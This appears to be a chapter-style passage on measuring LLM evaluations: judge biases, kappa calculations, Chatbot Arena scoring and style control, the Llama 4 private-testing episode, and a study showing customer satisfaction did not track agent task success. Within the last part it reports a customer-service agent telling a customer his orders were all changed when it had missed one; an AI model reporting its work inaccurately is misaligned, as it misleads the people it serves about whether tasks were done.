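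Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These were more consistent than the 2026 LLM judges and cost about a thirty-seventh as much, but all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Choosing between the two kinds by consistency would therefore favor the typed models, even though they were more biased.

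The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% on 400 MT-Bench pairs. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, it lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%. The remedy suits pairs that people often consider equal, but when every pair has a winner, it replaces correct verdicts with ties.

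### Cohen's kappa and the missing ties

On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.511. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad by about that much.

The formula for kappa is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

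Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce. To find p_e, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each label and adds the products. In Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, people preferred the first answer 39.5% of the time and the second 36.25%, and called a tie 24.25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's shares were 53.5%, 43.5% and 3%, so:

p_e = (0.395 × 0.535) + (0.3625 × 0.435) + (0.2425 × 0.03) ≈ 0.376

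The model and the people agreed on 66% of the pairs, which gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376), or about 0.455.

The same formula casts doubt on the 34-point gap. Agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511 imply chance agreement of 0.69. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to MT-Bench having three balanced labels, with chance agreement of about one third, but that would make kappa 0.77. Even two equally common labels would make it 0.70.

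Norman and colleagues' figures for raw agreement and kappa almost certainly cover different pairs. They report excluding pairs that people called ties from raw agreement, but mention no such exclusion for kappa. Soumik tested five of the same judges on MT-Bench and kept the ties in both figures. In the table, the first and third columns of numbers come from Norman and colleagues, and the other two come from Soumik.

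| Judge | Raw agreement, ties left out | Raw agreement, ties kept | Kappa in the audit | Kappa, ties kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 66.0% | 0.447 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 65.0% | 0.451 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 65.0% | 0.465 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 63.5% | 0.437 | 0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 58.0% | 0.440 | 0.358 |

For every judge except Claude Sonnet 4, the two kappas are within 0.03 of each other, while the raw agreement figures differ by at least 17 points. This is the pattern to expect if the audit dropped ties from raw agreement but kept them in kappa. If chance agreement was about 0.38 for Gemini 3.1 Pro as well, its kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 70% with ties included. About 15 points of its gap would then come from leaving out ties, and about 18 from chance.

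The figures for RewardBench, which has no tied labels, make sense. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement of 0.944 and kappa of 0.886 differ by only 6 points and imply chance agreement of 0.51, close to what two equally common labels would produce.

People called 97 of Soumik's 400 pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Pro called 12 ties. This difference may matter little for a claim about which of two models wins more often, as long as the judge's choices on the close pairs don't systematically favour one model. It matters much more for a claim that two models are equally good.

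The audit also gives a good reason to test judges on more than one collection of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B had the 5th highest kappa on MT-Bench and the 20th on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench kappas are so close that small differences move a judge several places, but the gap on JudgeBench was large, with Llama at 0.283 and the best judge at 0.875. MT-Bench labels record which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct. A judge can apparently match people's preferences about as well as other judges do and still be much worse at recognising a correct answer.

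### Measures of verbosity bias

Norman and colleagues also report that verbosity bias is now very small. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers, and all 21 correlations were below 0.011. They suggest that people who validate judges no longer need to emphasize this bias, at least when the judge compares two answers under standard instructions. Other ways of measuring the bias give less reassuring results.

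Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compare a judge's error rates, with people's preferences as the standard:

verbosity bias = P(judge is wrong, when people preferred the shorter answer) − P(judge is wrong, when people preferred the longer answer)

A positive number means that the judge leans towards longer answers. On a collection of conversations rated by people, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Saito and colleagues chose this measure because length can be a legitimate part of helpfulness. By their definition, an unbiased judge is wrong equally often about long and short answers, even if it picks one kind more often. The formula ignores how much longer an answer is, so it can miss a bias that appears only at certain length differences. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) applies an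 equivalent measure, the difference in accuracy, to judges of answers about images.

A third approach is to pad an answer and check whether the judge prefers the longer version. Soumik had a language model expand 50 answers, from an average of 64 words to 178, without adding any facts. An unbiased judge should rate each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer version minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12.

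In a control test, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, and the five judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. So they could all recognise when an answer was longer because it was more complete.

The padded pairs are good evidence that some judges favour longer responses, but weak evidence that Claude favours shorter ones. With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means that the shorter version won six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. The scores also depended on the prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, Claude's score rose to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26.

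The simplest measure of a judge's preference for length is how often it picks the longer answer. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) calculated this for answers in ten Indian languages. When the lengths differed by 40 to 100 words, the GPT-4 judge picked the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people did so slightly more often.

### How the results can all hold

Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.0011 in the audit but scored +0.44 on the padded pairs. These results can differ so much partly because both answers in a padded pair contain the same facts, so even a weak preference for length can decide the verdict. In an ordinary pair, one answer may be correct and the other wrong, and then a weak preference for length doesn't change the verdict.

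The correlation also depends on how often people prefer the longer answer. Suppose they prefer the shorter answer in 80 of 100 pairs and the longer answer in the other 20. A judge gets 40% of the first group wrong and 10% of the second. It therefore picks the longer answer 32 times in the first group and 18 times in the second, or 50 in all. If every pair has the same length difference, the correlation between length and verdict is zero, even though Saito and colleagues' formula gives a verbosity bias of 0.30.

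Even a perfect judge will show a positive correlation with length if longer answers are usually better. The audit's correlation accounts only for length, while the regression behind AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate also includes terms for the model and the instruction.

Still, these explanations don't easily account for correlations as small as the audit's. The pool in the example is unusual, since Hu and colleagues found that people generally preferred the longer answers. And with 2,391 pairs, sampling error alone would typically move a correlation of zero by about 0.02, yet all 21 judges' correlations were closer to zero than that, most of them within 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so a single coincidence might explain all 21 results. The calculation might also contain an error. If it recorded each verdict by position but did not reverse the length difference when the answers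 swapped places, the two orders would cancel out, and any consistent judge would get a correlation near zero.

The padding tests suggest that stronger judges have less verbosity bias, but still have some. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless string of text to answers and found that the effect was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, found that these judges were more vulnerable to wordy rewrites than to changes of order.

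The result also depends on which answer is padded. A judge that dislikes padding will look unbiased if the tester pads only the worse answer, because it would have rejected that answer anyway. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another. For these reasons, the audit's suggestion to pay less attention to verbosity bias seems premature.

### A length effect that passed every reliability check

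In the audit, swapping the answers exposed a bias that repeating the judgments had not. A preference for length is harder to expose, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for researchers in applied linguistics, demonstrates this with simulated data. In the simulation, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time. Three human raters and three language models score how appropriate each request is, from 0 to 5. The models use four wordings of the same instructions and score every request five times with each wording, for 7,200 scores in all. Kishore built in a length effect, so the models, but not the human raters, give longer requests higher scores.

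The first check is whether a model repeats its own scores. Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was between 0.91 and 0.94 for each of the 12 combinations of model and wording, and many studies would run no further checks.

The next check uses generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that divides the variance in scores among several sources. It asks how well scores would hold up with a different, equally acceptable model or wording. If a researcher averages over some number of wordings, models and runs, the generalizability coefficient is:

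G = V / (V + V_w / wordings + V_m / models + V_wm / (wordings × models) + V_r / (wordings × models × runs))

V is the variance between requests that is common to all the models and wordings. V_w, V_m and V_wm are the variances that arise because different wordings, models and combinations of the two rank the requests differently, and V_r is the variation between runs. In the simulation, V is 1.089, V_w is 0.052, V_m is 0.154, V_wm is 0.072 and V_r is 0.108.

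One run of one model with one wording gives G = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74. Running it five times raises G to just 0.78, because repetition reduces only the last term. Two models with two wordings each reach 0.88 with only four runs in total. All three models with all four wordings reach 0.93 with one run per combination.

Yang and colleagues' experiments with real judges also suggest that repeating a question improves accuracy only slightly. The smallest Qwen3 model judged 46.3% of LLMBar pairs correctly when they asked it once, and 48.2% when they took the majority of five verdicts.

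This is a better reliability check than repeating one prompt, but it still missed the length effect. Every model favoured longer requests under every wording, so the effect became part of V, which is supposed to represent real differences between requests. A shared bias therefore raises G. The variance between requests was 1.089 in the models' scores and 0.871 in the human raters'.

Agreement with people didn't reveal the problem either. The models' average score correlated at 0.88 with the human average, and the two had almost the same mean. Kishore found the effect only by subtracting the human score from the models' score for each request and testing whether the difference depended on length. The difference rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation in length, which was 9.5 words.

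Length correlated with the human scores too, at 0.38, because polite explanations add words. Kishore's test treats that correlation as legitimate and looks for anything beyond it. The test would miss a preference for length that the human raters shared. Kishore deliberately built the effect into the simulation, so the simulation can't show how often real evaluations contain one.

### The same coefficient with and without errors

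In Zhu's study of checklist marking, the inter-item coefficient KR-20 was almost the same for the judge's marks (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523) because two effects of the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. Random errors at the same rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470. The judge's errors instead clustered by question and within answers. When a judge is too generous to the same answer on several points, its marks on those points appear to agree, and this raised the coefficient back to 0.522.

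So the near-identical figures were partly a coincidence, and answers to only 13 questions were too few to rule out a difference of 0.05 in either direction. The coefficient can stay almost the same even when the error rate doubles, if the pool of answers is different. In one of Zhu's simulations, a judge that was wrong 10% of the time got a coefficient of 0.451, while another that was wrong 20% of the time got 0.457 because the answers it marked varied more in quality.

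Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on the correct labels, to learn what a judge that made no errors would score on the same answers. The dependability index failed this check badly, scoring the correct labels between 0.54 and 0.68, depending on the pass mark. People can easily mistake the index for the probability that a decision to pass or fail an answer is right, because it concerns such decisions and lies between 0 and 1, but that probability is 1 for the correct labels.

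Zhu could also use the correct labels to locate the judge's errors. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team would know which points to rewrite.

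## Chatbot Arena: from users' votes to claims about the best model

Chatbot Arena gets its scores from people instead of a language model. The research group LMSYS launched the website in spring 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or call a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. By May 2025, LMArena had collected over 3 million votes and evaluated more than 400 models.

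Developers can't train on a fixed list of questions because visitors write their own. The models are anonymous, so a brand's reputation shouldn't sway the vote. But a vote records only which of two answers somebody liked better, and people use the ranking to support much larger claims.

### From votes to scores

Each visitor compares only two models out of hundreds. To combine the votes, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every model one score. The difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other:

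P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model. Only the differences between scores affect the predicted chances, so the scale needs an arbitrary anchor. Arena fixed the score of the open model Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114.

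Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 64 of 100, and nobody has compared A with C. The best-fitting scores put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. A is then 200 points above C, so the statistical model predicts that A would win 76% of the votes between them.

Now suppose visitors do compare A with C 100 times, and A wins only 60. No three scores can reproduce all three results. The best-fitting scores put A 57 points above B and B 57 points above C, which predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, B beats C 58%, and A beats C 66%. These scores still rank the models in the right order, but all three predicted percentages are wrong.

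Something similar happens on the real site. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. A laboratory that compares the scores of its old and new versions will therefore tend to underestimate how clearly voters prefer one over the other. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

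Every score also has a confidence interval, and Arena uses these intervals to report the best and worst rank each model could have. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. For example, LMArena's release of its ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, includes plain Bradley-Terry scores for a public set of votes from July 2025. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came ninth with 1,067 points and an interval from 1,059 to 1,075. Only three models had intervals entirely above that, so its best possible rank was fourth. The intervals account for chance variation in which votes came in, but not for any lasting preference that the voters share.

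### Three claims a high rank might support

The most modest claim is that Arena's visitors prefer a model's answers. Supporting this claim requires enough votes from people who don't know which model they are judging. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site limits how often a popular prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its name. Since September 2025, it has also removed users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

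Even this claim has weak points. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the public data do not identify voters and that one person may have voted many times, so a model could win most of the votes without being the favourite of most visitors. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that the top places can also depend on very few votes.

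A larger claim is that most users of language models would prefer the model. Supporting it requires knowing who visits the site and what they ask, or getting the same result from a different group of people. In its 2025 policy, LMArena wrote that it believed an open site would attract users who reflect the wider population, but the claim needs evidence that it does. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* has separate sections on a rival leaderboard's users and their prompts, which is the kind of information needed.

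The mix of requests can also change. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons of two models, and in May it started counting the votes from those comparisons. The requests in them were longer and harder, and more were about coding.

The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, whose rankings can be compared with Arena's. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, ranked 116 models from about 137,000 French-language votes. For the 49 models that also appeared on Arena, the Spearman correlation between the two sites' unadjusted rankings was 0.79. With Arena's French-language ranking, the correlation was 0.78 for 40 models. So the two groups of users broadly agree about which models are good, but one site's ranking is a poor predictor of small differences on the other.

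The strongest claim is that the model is more capable or more accurate. Supporting it requires questions with known answers, or evaluators who can check what they read, which ordinary visitors often can't do. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each spend up to six days turning the same base model into a chatbot, then tested the chatbots both on 20 benchmarks and in their own blind arena.

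Progress on the 12 benchmarks most suited to the comparison correlated at 0.73 with people's ratings, so the votes contained information about ability. But voters ranked the chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, eighth of ten. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner.

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days of training. Eight of the ten chatbots improved their ratings relative to a reference model from NVIDIA, even after an adjustment for length and formatting. Benchmark results hardly changed, and those changes had no clear relationship with the changes in ratings (the correlation was −0.19), though ten chatbots are too few to measure that relationship well. Still, the experiment directly shows that developers can use votes to win more votes without much measurable gain in capability.

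### Style control

Why did GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, rank so high in 2024, when users often found the lower-ranked Claude models better? Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post that LMSYS published in August 2024, suspected that the answer was partly style. They added four terms to the Bradley-Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

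The β values are the models' strengths. Multiplying them by about 174 and adding a constant gives the Arena scores. The z values describe how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each γ is the weight of one of these differences, and the regression estimates the weights and the strengths together.

To calculate a z value, one divides the difference between the two answers' counts by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 gives 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 20 / 60, or 0.33. The same 20-token difference thus produces a much larger value when both answers are short. As in AlpacaEval's correction, the result is then divided by its standard deviation to make the four weights comparable.

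Arena's regression uses one length weight for all models, while AlpacaEval's estimates a separate length effect for each. If one model's long answers contain useful explanations and another's contain padding, both get the same deduction for the same extra length.

Length had by far the largest weight of the style factors, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a 43-point advantage. The same difference in list items would be equivalent to about 5 points.

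The correction moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third.

Length has not been so dominant everywhere. In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, lists and bold text had larger weights than length, but in the second round length had the largest weight. Both rounds were small, and the estimates are uncertain. On Compar:IA, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8% higher odds. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, so a regression has to divide a shared effect among the three features, and the division depends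 on which other variables are included.

In April 2025, Arena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbots' responses into five categories from very negative to very positive. Controlling for these as well as the earlier features moved Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick down in the ranking and Claude 3.7 up. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

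Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some visitors who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and vote for the one that does it with conviction. A model that stays polite in those conversations has not followed the user's instruction, so a correction that treats tone as separate from quality will get such cases wrong.

Style control has been the default view of Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025, and Huang and colleagues still describe it as the default in October 2026. They list the four original features, so the default apparently doesn't adjust for emojis or tone. In August 2025, Arena at first made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard, because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena added two further terms for votes that begin in ordinary chats. One corrects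 for an advantage of the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model the visitor was already talking to.

A style-controlled score, like AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same style, so applying style control by default changes what first place means. Compar:IA, which also applies it by default, is an extreme example. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 was first on its live leaderboard with the adjustment but 47th without it, so its first place did not mean that French users liked its answers best. The adjustment also moved Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

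### Llama 4 and private testing

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with an excellent Arena result, but a different version of the model had earned it. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena complained that Meta should have made clear that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the version that people could download.

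LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* ranked the released version 86th in October 2025. The experimental version was ninth in the plain ranking of the July data. The two lists covered different sets of models and may have treated style differently, so the 77-place difference is only a rough measure of the gap between the versions.

More votes would not have helped, because they would have produced a more precise score for the experimental model but no information about the model that Meta's customers were going to use. The experimental model may well have deserved its popularity with visitors, but people were wrong to apply its score to a different model.

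*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined a wider problem that Willison connected with the Llama episode. Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and LMArena counted more than 300 such tests by late April 2025. The paper found that some developers privately tested several variants without disclosing it and published only their favourable scores. It also found that proprietary developers had much better access to Arena's data than open-source ones, which made it easier for them to tailor models to the site. Arena had also retired many models without telling their developers, which made the rankings less reliable.

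Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and selects the one with the highest score. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 8 points, the selected variant's score will be about 12 points too high on average, purely by luck. Collecting four times as many votes would halve the error and reduce this excess to about 6 points. Scoring the selected variant only on new votes would remove it.

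But the variants will usually differ in how much visitors like them. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will on average be about 31 points above the typical variant, and collecting more votes will not remove that lead. Visitors do prefer the chosen variant, but its score no longer allows a fair comparison with a rival who submitted only one. Nor does the score show that the developer has made a more capable model, because the variant may have won by being warmer or using more lists.

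Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Llama problem fairly directly. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. Scores from anonymous tests stay marked as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, which should remove most of the effect of luck. But developers may still test several variants and see the results privately, so they can select for what Arena's visitors like.

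### Is style part of quality?

Arena says it aims to reflect the voices of its community, and it treats tone and formatting as part of what people prefer. This is reasonable if preference is the construct. Headers help readers find the relevant part of a long answer, so voting for the clearer layout is not a mistake. In that case, removing the effect of style removes part of what the votes were supposed to measure.

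If accuracy is the construct, style is irrelevant, because formatting such as bold text doesn't affect whether a statement is true. But controlling for style doesn't turn a measure of preference into a measure of accuracy. Voters may still favor answers that sound confident, agree with their own opinions, or contain mistakes they didn't notice.

The correction may also remove some of the credit for accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that longer answers can also have more substance. They give the example of a model that works through a reasoning question step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. As with AlpacaEval's correction, the regression may attribute the improvement to length.

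Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusted rankings track capability better. They compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven measures that don't rely on arena votes:

| Measure of capability | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (combines many benchmarks) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
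| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

The figures are Spearman correlations. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation on the other four measures. None of the seven decreases from that adjustment was statistically clear, and the comparison with the Epoch index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, the models with the most striking changes. So the results don't show that style control makes the ranking worse, though they do count against the common assumption that it brings the ranking closer to ability.

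The chatbot that gained most in Huang and colleagues' second round shows how hard it is to separate style from substance. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-adjusted rating rose from 207 points below the NVIDIA model to 35 points below. An answer of 61 tokens is only a few sentences, so the longer ones probably included things that people needed. But the four style terms may not fully capture the effect of such a large change in length, so some of the gain may still be stylistic.

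Bold text had much less influence in longer conversations on Compar:IA. In the formatting-only analysis, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when the visitor had asked one question, and 7% higher odds when the visitor had asked several. Visitors decide for themselves whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits, so this difference doesn't show that formatting impresses people mainly at first glance.

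An experiment could separate the explanations by changing how an answer is presented, but not its content, before people vote. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. For now, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so readers can see which models' ranks depend on the adjustment. Arena publishes both versions for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

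## Customer-service agents: satisfaction ratings that did not track task success

Arena records which answer a visitor liked, but it cannot check whether the answer did what the visitor needed. Customer service allows that check, because a refund or a changed booking leaves a record in a database. Developers often choose between customer-service agents by having a language model play the customers and an LLM judge score each agent's conversations with them. They then release the agent with the higher average. This method costs a few cents per conversation and needs no real customers. Developers usually validate the judge by showing that its scores match people's satisfaction. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper from Amazon, used database records to test whether the satisfying conversations were also the ones in which the agent had done its job.

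### How the conversations and the check worked

The tasks came from the retail and airline sections of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The agent gets a set of company rules and the tools to look up and change orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer from a script. Bodhwani and colleagues also gave each customer one of six personalities: cooperative, impatient and rude, distracted, anxious, terse, or a skeptical negotiator. The personality changed the customer's tone and patience but not the facts of the request.

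After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. For airline tasks, it also checks that the agent passed on the required information, and no language model is involved. For retail tasks, a language model assesses some further requirements, but this changed the result in only 113 of the 2,537 conversations where it applied. An agent succeeds if it reaches the outcome the company's rules call for, so one that correctly refuses a forbidden refund passes even if the customer is unhappy.

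Three people outside the project read 150 of the conversations and rated them from 1 to 7. They saw only what the customer could see, and they didn't know which tasks had succeeded. Their instructions were to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics".

The LLM judges had two roles. As a shopper, a judge saw the same visible conversation as the people and rated how the interaction felt. As a supervisor, it also saw the customer's task and the agent's tool calls, and scored whether the agent had followed the rules, solved the problem, and worked efficiently and professionally, in that order of priority.

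In one retail task, a customer wanted to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small, purple, polyester V-neck. The agent told him the changes had gone through. The human raters gave the conversation an average of 5.5, and the judge gave it 7 in both roles. But the agent had missed one of the orders, so the task failed.

### Reliable ratings with no visible link to success

The three human raters agreed well on satisfaction, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79. Claude Opus 4.8's scores correlated with theirs at 0.846 and GPT-5.5's at 0.827. Both are close to 0.85, which Bodhwani and colleagues give as the ceiling set by agreement between people. On the usual evidence, a developer would accept either model as a substitute for human raters.

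With a reliability of 0.79, the correlation between satisfaction and success could have been as high as √0.79, or 0.89. The observed correlation was −0.147, so people were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the successful conversations. For 150 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.01, so there may be no relationship, but a strong positive one is very unlikely.

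The people also rated respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether they would return. None of these ratings tracked task success either, and their correlations with it ranged from −0.17 to 0.09. The five ratings correlated with one another at 0.61 to 0.97, so they mostly captured one general impression.

Most failures were probably hard to notice from the conversation. In a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, 96.5% of the 1,485 failures ended normally. Even an interrupted conversation can seem pleasant. People gave an average rating of 4.64 to a version of one agent that was limited to so few steps that it never completed a task. The standard version completed 67% of its tasks and averaged 4.15.

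Ratings also depended on the customer's personality. Agents succeeded 38% of the time with both anxious customers and skeptical negotiators, but the shopper judge's average ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points. If human readers respond to a customer's tone in similar ways, this would help them agree without helping them recognise success.

### Why the base rate matters

People gave 40 of the 150 conversations an average rating of 5 or more, which Bodhwani and colleagues count as satisfied. The agent had failed at the task in 23 of these 40, or 57.5%.

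The meaning of that figure depends on the base rate, which is how often agents failed across all the conversations. High satisfaction would have suggested a lower chance of failure if the base rate had been 90%, and a higher chance if it had been only 20%. Of the 150 conversations, 86 had failed, or 57.3%. Among the 110 with lower ratings, 63 had failed, which is also 57.3%. So knowing that people were satisfied with a conversation made almost no difference to the estimated chance that it had failed.

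Forty cases leave a lot of uncertainty, though. The standard error of the failure rate is:

√(0.575 × 0.425 / 40) ≈ 0.078

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 42% to 73%. The interval for the difference between the satisfying conversations and the others extends about 18 percentage points in each direction, so high satisfaction could go with noticeably fewer failures or noticeably more. These counts can't establish Bodhwani and colleagues' claim that satisfaction carries "essentially no information about task success". The correlation is better evidence because it uses the whole rating scale instead of one cutoff.

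Both calculations also treat the 150 conversations as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The conversations apparently came from 12 versions of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which the researchers had deliberately crippled with tight limits. People's ratings averaged about 3.3 for the crippled versions and 4.2 for the other eight, so satisfaction did help distinguish the two groups. The overall correlation was still negative, so higher ratings probably went with failure among the working versions. Correct refusals might explain this, because they count as successes but can annoy customers.

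The base rate also affects how to interpret some of the study's other evidence. Bodhwani and colleagues set 20% as the highest acceptable failure rate among the conversations each group of raters approved. Every group exceeded that limit, but this is hardly surprising given that 57% of all conversations in the pool failed.

Bodhwani and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment on 216 retail conversations, with GPT-5.4 playing the customers instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the conversations that the shopper judge found satisfying, 69.8% had failed, compared with 52.9% for the original customers. They take this as confirmation that the gap between satisfaction and success persists. But the overall failure rates were 79% with GPT-5.4 and 68% with Claude. Conversations the judge found satisfying therefore failed less often than conversations overall, by about 9 and 15 percentage points,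 so the satisfaction ratings did carry some information about success.

A smaller check used 50 conversations with a mathematics tutor. In one, the tutor calculated that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and the student rated the conversation 10 out of 10. Of the 31 conversations that people rated 8 or higher, 12 (39%) contained a wrong answer. Satisfied students can therefore leave with wrong answers, but without the error rate for all 50 conversations, we can't tell whether satisfaction is related to correctness.

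### A judge that saw what the agent did

The supervisor judge did much better on the larger set, where 40.2% of conversations had failed. Of the 1,460 conversations it scored 5 or higher, 292 (20.0%) had failed, about half the overall rate. The table compares the judge with the other evaluators, using Claude Opus 4.8 in both of the judge's roles.

| Evaluator | Conversations in the pool | Failure rate in the pool | Failure rate among those rated 5 or higher |
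|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 150 | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Shopper judge | 150 | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| Supervisor judge | 150 | 57.3% | 47.6% |
| Shopper judge | About 3,700 | 40.2% | 32.7% |
| Supervisor judge | About 3,700 | 40.2% | 20.0% |

The people's 57.5% and the supervisor judge's 20.0% are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of conversations. On the people's 150 conversations, the supervisor judge reduced failures by only about 10 points, and GPT-5.5 in the same role by about 6. The larger set contained agents of very different ability, so some of the judge's success there may have come from recognising weak agents.

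Another measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the larger set, it was 0.73 for the supervisor judge and 0.49 for the shopper judge. The 0.49 is hard to reconcile with the table, where the failure rate drops from 40.2% to 32.7% when the shopper judge approves. Both can be right only if higher ratings went with more failures elsewhere on the scale.

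Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that an evaluator's access to evidence matters more than its ability. That is plausible, but the supervisor and the shopper also answered different questions. A judge that sees every tool call might still ignore them if asked only how the conversation felt. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask about success when the judge can't see the tool calls, and about satisfaction when it can.

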